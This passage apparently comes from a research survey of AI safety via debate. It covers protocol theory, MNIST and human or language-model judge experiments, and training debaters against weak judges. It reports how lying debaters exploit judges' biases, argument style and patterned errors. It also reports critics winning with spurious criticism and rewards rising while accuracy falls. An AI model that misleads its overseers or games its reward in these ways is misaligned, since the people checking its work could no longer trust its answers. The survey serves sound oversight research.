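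The same post considers letting Bob test whether Alice can do what she says. In the example about primes, Bob could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain interval contains a factor of the result. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she bluffs. For this to work, Bob must make up problems that look just like the real one but whose solutions he knows. For some problems built from cryptographic functions, making them up this way is as hard as solving them. The fresh copy could also say that it doesn't know, and nobody has worked out when the judge should count that against Alice.

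### Asking Bob for probabilities

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced a protocol that expands only part of the argument and doesn't ask Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

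Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. He can still be certain that the whole claim is false, because he states probabilities for combinations of answers and can say that exactly one subclaim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the other, so her average gain is zero. She can gain on average only if she knows something that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

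Bob might also cheat by calling a true claim false and then giving reasonable probabilities for its parts. Alice therefore earns a reward if she correctly predicted whether his probability for a claim would be higher or lower than his probabilities for its subclaims imply. The possible rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who finally exposes an inconsistency earns more than she lost in earlier rounds.

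This works only if the argument is stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. If ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10. Bob could then deny a true conclusion outright while lowering his probability for each subclaim by only ten percentage points, and Alice would have little to attack.

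*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the theory. It guarantees completeness in the sense that an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument, if she can split the claim stably and answer every subclaim. It guarantees soundness in the sense that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that holds her average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, she loses, which makes the protocol less useful but no less safe.

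The paper's first version had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own, and the condition must hold even when the errors tend to occur together. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and joined the paper as authors.

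The corrected soundness result still has important limits. The bound on Bob's computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof constructs Bob by correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training will find him. Because Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for each update to Alice. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so Alice might still lie successfully on a particular one.

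### Spot checks on arguments that can survive errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these weaknesses with a simpler protocol. Suppose Alice claims that most of 60 studies support some conclusion, and lists 40 that she says do. If the majority claim is false, at most 30 studies support the conclusion, so she has misreported at least 10 of the 40. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because picking one of the 40 at random gives him at least a 1/4 chance of finding a misreported study.

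If Alice had said that 31 of the 60 studies support the conclusion, a single misreported study could overturn the majority, and Bob would have only a 1/31 chance of finding it. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too fragile, and Alice loses immediately. To measure fragility, Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of Alice's split. He gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 40 supporting studies, he gives each a weight of 1/10, for a total of 4. With 31, each needs a weight of 1, for a total of 31. This is the same quantity as the ρ in prover-estimator debate. Bob also uses the weights to decide how often to pick each subclaim.

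The debate then continues on the subclaim Bob picked. Suppose each study's support depends on 60 smaller claims, and each of those on 60 more, always with ρ = 4. After three levels, a person judges a single bottom-level claim. If Alice's original answer was false, she loses with probability at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. A person who judged about 190 runs would catch her at least once with 95% probability, whereas the full argument has 60³ = 216,000 bottom-level claims. In each run, an honest Alice has to answer only 180 subclaims, 60 at each level.

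Honesty is now a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. If Alice's answer is right and she has a sturdy enough argument for it, she wins every run by answering truthfully, even if Bob has unlimited computing power. If her answer is wrong, Bob only has to follow the sampling rule, without adapting to her strategy as he had to in prover-estimator debate. The guarantee also holds for each question separately. But it assumes that the person at the bottom level is always right. If people erred in 1% of checks, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 runs about 85% of the time, so a designer couldn't treat one loss as proof of a lie.

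The protocol also stops Alice's trick with the prime factors. She needs every interval to be free of factors, so a limit of ρ = 4 allows her at most four intervals per level, or 64 after three levels, each still far too long for a person to check. But the same limit rules out a correct mathematical proof with hundreds of essential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and leave the rest to debate.

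Li and colleagues also prove that no other set of rules can do much better on the same kind of argument. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the bottom-level questions are different, a checker that is right with probability 1 − δ needs at least (1 − 2δ) × ρ^d human judgements. In the three-level example, being right 90% of the time takes at least 52 judgements. This holds even if Bob is honest, cooperates with the judge and can see the whole argument in advance. The bound also counts Bob's predictions of what people would say, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge needs only one human judgement but Bob might have to make 216,000 predictions.

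The lower bound applies to protocols that treat human judgement as a black box, as all earlier theoretical work on debate did. A protocol might avoid the bound by using some known structure in how people judge. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could write out human judgement in full, as Shamir's method would require, but they hope a weaker assumption about it might be enough. A protocol might also use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, whereas theirs only requires him to understand how her argument fits together.

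## How well judges do: MNIST, people and language models

The guarantees above mostly assume a judge who gets the last step right. In 2018, Irving and colleagues began testing debate with a less reliable judge, a small neural network that classified handwritten digits from a few pixels and was wrong about half the time.

### Four or six pixels

MNIST is a standard collection of small images of the digits 0 to 9, written in white on black. Irving and colleagues trained one judge to name the digit from six nonzero pixels (ones that aren't black) picked at random, and another to do it from four. They then fixed the judges and had two players debate each test image:

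1. Both players see the image, and the judge doesn't.
2. The honest player names the correct digit and the liar names a different one.
3. They take turns revealing one nonzero pixel until the judge has four or six.
4. The judge gives every digit a score, and the player whose digit scores higher wins.

The players chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the moves that have done best so far. They simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, using the judge to score the outcomes. The liar got nine attempts per image, one for each wrong digit, and won if any of them succeeded.

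In a second version, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance. The judge chose from all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one.

| Judge's accuracy | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate with precommitment | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| – honest player first | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| – liar first | 86.7% | 90.4% |
| Debate without precommitment | 59.7% | 74.4% |
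| – honest player first | 51.0% | 67.4% |
| – liar first | 68.4% | 81.5% |

The honest player did better when the liar moved first. Irving and colleagues explain that if the first player has a winning strategy, the second can steal it by ignoring the first player's latest pixel. With four pixels and no precommitment, an honest player who moved first barely helped the judge.

The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% overstates how much debate helped, because the judge had to choose among ten digits without a debate but only between two in the precommitted debate. The version without precommitment is a fairer comparison, since the judge chose among ten digits both times. In that version, debate raised accuracy by 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four, even though a player trying to mislead the judge picked half of the pixels.

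The experiment also avoided two of the hardest problems. First, a player could reveal an unrepresentative pixel but couldn't lie about its colour, whereas a debater using words can say anything. Second, the players weren't trained to debate, but searched for good moves with full access to the judge. The results therefore suggest that honesty usually wins under strong play, but not that training would lead to honesty.

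Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. For example, a liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels, because without it an honest player could have ruled out an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

The cat-or-dog game added language and human players. Each debater could reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. This was enough because if Alice said that a pixel was green and Bob didn't reveal it to disprove her, he was in effect admitting that she was right. Irving and colleagues ran no formal experiment, and they add that someone could accept that honesty wins this game and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions.

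### Debaters who have read the story

Few AI systems in 2018 could reason better than their judges, so Irving and colleagues gave the players information that the judge lacked. Many later experiments did the same with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. Only the debaters read the story, but they can show the judge verified quotations from it, much as the MNIST players revealed pixels.

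In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy, the usual comparison for debate. A single expert with no opponent argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Consultancy stands in for RLHF, where a person rates an answer without hearing the case against it.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve people's answers. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that longer debates between people beat consultancy when the judge couldn't see the story. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and it helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. The human judges did better than the AI ones.

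These successes may owe a lot to the judge not having read the story, since every quotation then gives the judge new information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tried mathematics, coding and logic tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. On those tasks, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

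Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at this harder case, using 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the three model pairings where debate helped, it raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers.

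In the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising right answers, the judges also checked solutions less often after a critique, and summarised the critic's objections instead of testing them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any pairing, so a single critique may be enough when the debaters aren't being trained. With only five pairings, it's hard to tell these explanations from the simpler one that more capable models do better. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the team's update, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition as a minimum level of capability for the judge.

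### What judges already believe

If Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, Bob may not be able to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues call this belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. Since a debate follows only one line of argument, it may also rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or identifying the questions people judge badly and not relying on debate for those.

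Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, where many people have firm opinions. Judges did 4–10% better with debate than with consultancy. Those with mainstream beliefs, who already leaned towards the truth, improved by up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims, and sceptical judges improved by 4.7%.

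Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including mirror-image biological molecules. About half of their human judges began with a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements about a detail of the topic, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

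People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. This favours debate, but by less than the 16-point gain suggests. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group and below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may just be a return towards that level. The study also split its 507 participants across five set-ups, so each figure is based on far fewer people.

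People's confidence after a debate helped indicate whether they were right. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgements that people were at least 85% confident in, 75% of these were correct, but this excluded almost three quarters of all judgements.

AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop wasn't statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think the larger models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so a debate gave them little new information.

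The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a particular belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief, raising its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when the belief was false. The judges had conflicting instructions, to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The differences may therefore reflect how each model follows instructions more than how it weighs arguments.

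The style of an argument can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged an AI-written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side argued in a style designed to exploit a common bias, though the evidence in the story stayed the same. This shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only the debates in which the style swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a random change of style would probably matter less. Only 30% of people noticed which side was using such a style, and they were less likely to choose that side.

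People in the detective study were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. By contrast, the MNIST game favoured the second player, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that taking turns favoured the second debater. The detective study doesn't really contradict these results, because it used only four stories and the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues avoided the issue by having both debaters write each turn simultaneously and by swapping the order in which judges read the two sides.

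### Training against a judge

Debaters that train against a judge have much longer to find its weaknesses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* gave the first evidence that such training can help, but its debaters argued about a story the judge couldn't see and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues dropped both conditions in a 2026 experiment with mathematics problems. Alice was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own.

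When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her true accuracy peaked and then fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain in peak accuracy. A developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

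They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge unreliable sooner, but letting Alice answer Bob's critique offset much of this effect. In another test, they told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and she was about as accurate as usual, presumably because solving the problem was the easiest way to win.

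Another test gave less encouraging results. It used the correct answers to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth. He improved only slowly, even though he could learn to recognise correct solutions when that was his only task. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for Bob to learn much. If so, improving the critic will help only up to a point unless the judge improves too.

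Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by another group in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious criticism, so the judge's verdicts got worse. They note that the debaters' model could already solve most of that experiment's easier problems before training. Together, the two results suggest that Alice can improve even while Bob is misleading the judge. That may be acceptable if a developer wants only Alice's answers, but not if people also need to trust Bob's criticism of them.

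Researchers disagree about whether Bob, the critic, needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 without training any models. It generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a weak judge score them. It then calculated what would happen if each player could pick its best option from a growing number of samples. On programming questions, picking the solutions the judge liked best made accuracy worse, and adding a critic fixed this. Also picking the most damaging critiques made no significant difference.

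Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where a critic that wasn't trained alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The Arcadia experiment covered only 28 questions, and picking from existing answers can't produce the tricks a model learns over thousands of training steps. The Arcadia researchers suggest that a trained critic may start to matter only once Alice has learned to get past an untrained one. This seems the most likely explanation for the different results, but nobody has tested it directly.

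*When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, is an early test of prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which Bob gives probabilities instead of finding the flaw. They trained language models to play it on long reading tasks and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Judges who make mistakes

Theorists have recently started to ask what debaters can learn from a judge's verdicts. In the PSPACE theorem, Alice has a winning strategy exactly when her answer is right. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues point out that she may still be unable to find it.

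In their model, the debaters don't know how the judge decides, only that the judge is one of a known set. Each round brings a new question. Alice proposes an answer, the debaters argue over it, and they learn the verdict but not the right answer. They have to work out from the verdicts which judge they are facing, and therefore which answers are right.

Lechner and colleagues prove that for some problems of this kind, debaters who try to beat each other never learn, while debaters who cooperate make only a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating debaters in the proof share the goal of answering correctly, and a developer who can't recognise correct answers has no direct way to reward that. The proof therefore doesn't imply that developers should simply reward cooperation.

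Wrong verdicts can make learning much harder. Lechner and colleagues show that for any constant d above 1, there are problems where the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but where k wrong verdicts force every learner to make on the order of d × k mistakes. Suppose d is 10 and the judge gets 100 verdicts wrong. A learner in the ordinary setting, which sees the right answers apart from 100 false ones, would make roughly 100 mistakes plus a smaller number that depends on the problem. Debaters could make around 1,000. This is a worst case, and real training problems may be much easier, but the result means that a judge who is wrong 1% of the time doesn't guarantee debaters who are wrong about 1% of the time, however long they train.

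Errors that follow a pattern are worse still, because a liar can steer the debate towards them, as one could with the judge who believed that 91 was prime. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in 2026 that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. If three judges each err 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

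When Carro and colleagues combined people's individual judgements by vote, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in their study. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding added nothing. Panels of AI judges made up of copies of one model didn't benefit significantly from voting, and seven copies did no better than three.

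Discussion even made these identical judges slightly worse. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave in to the majority 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, this pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers varied the models and personas together, so they can't tell which mattered. They also assigned the statements that the debaters argued for, and no debater was looking for a question that the whole jury would get wrong.
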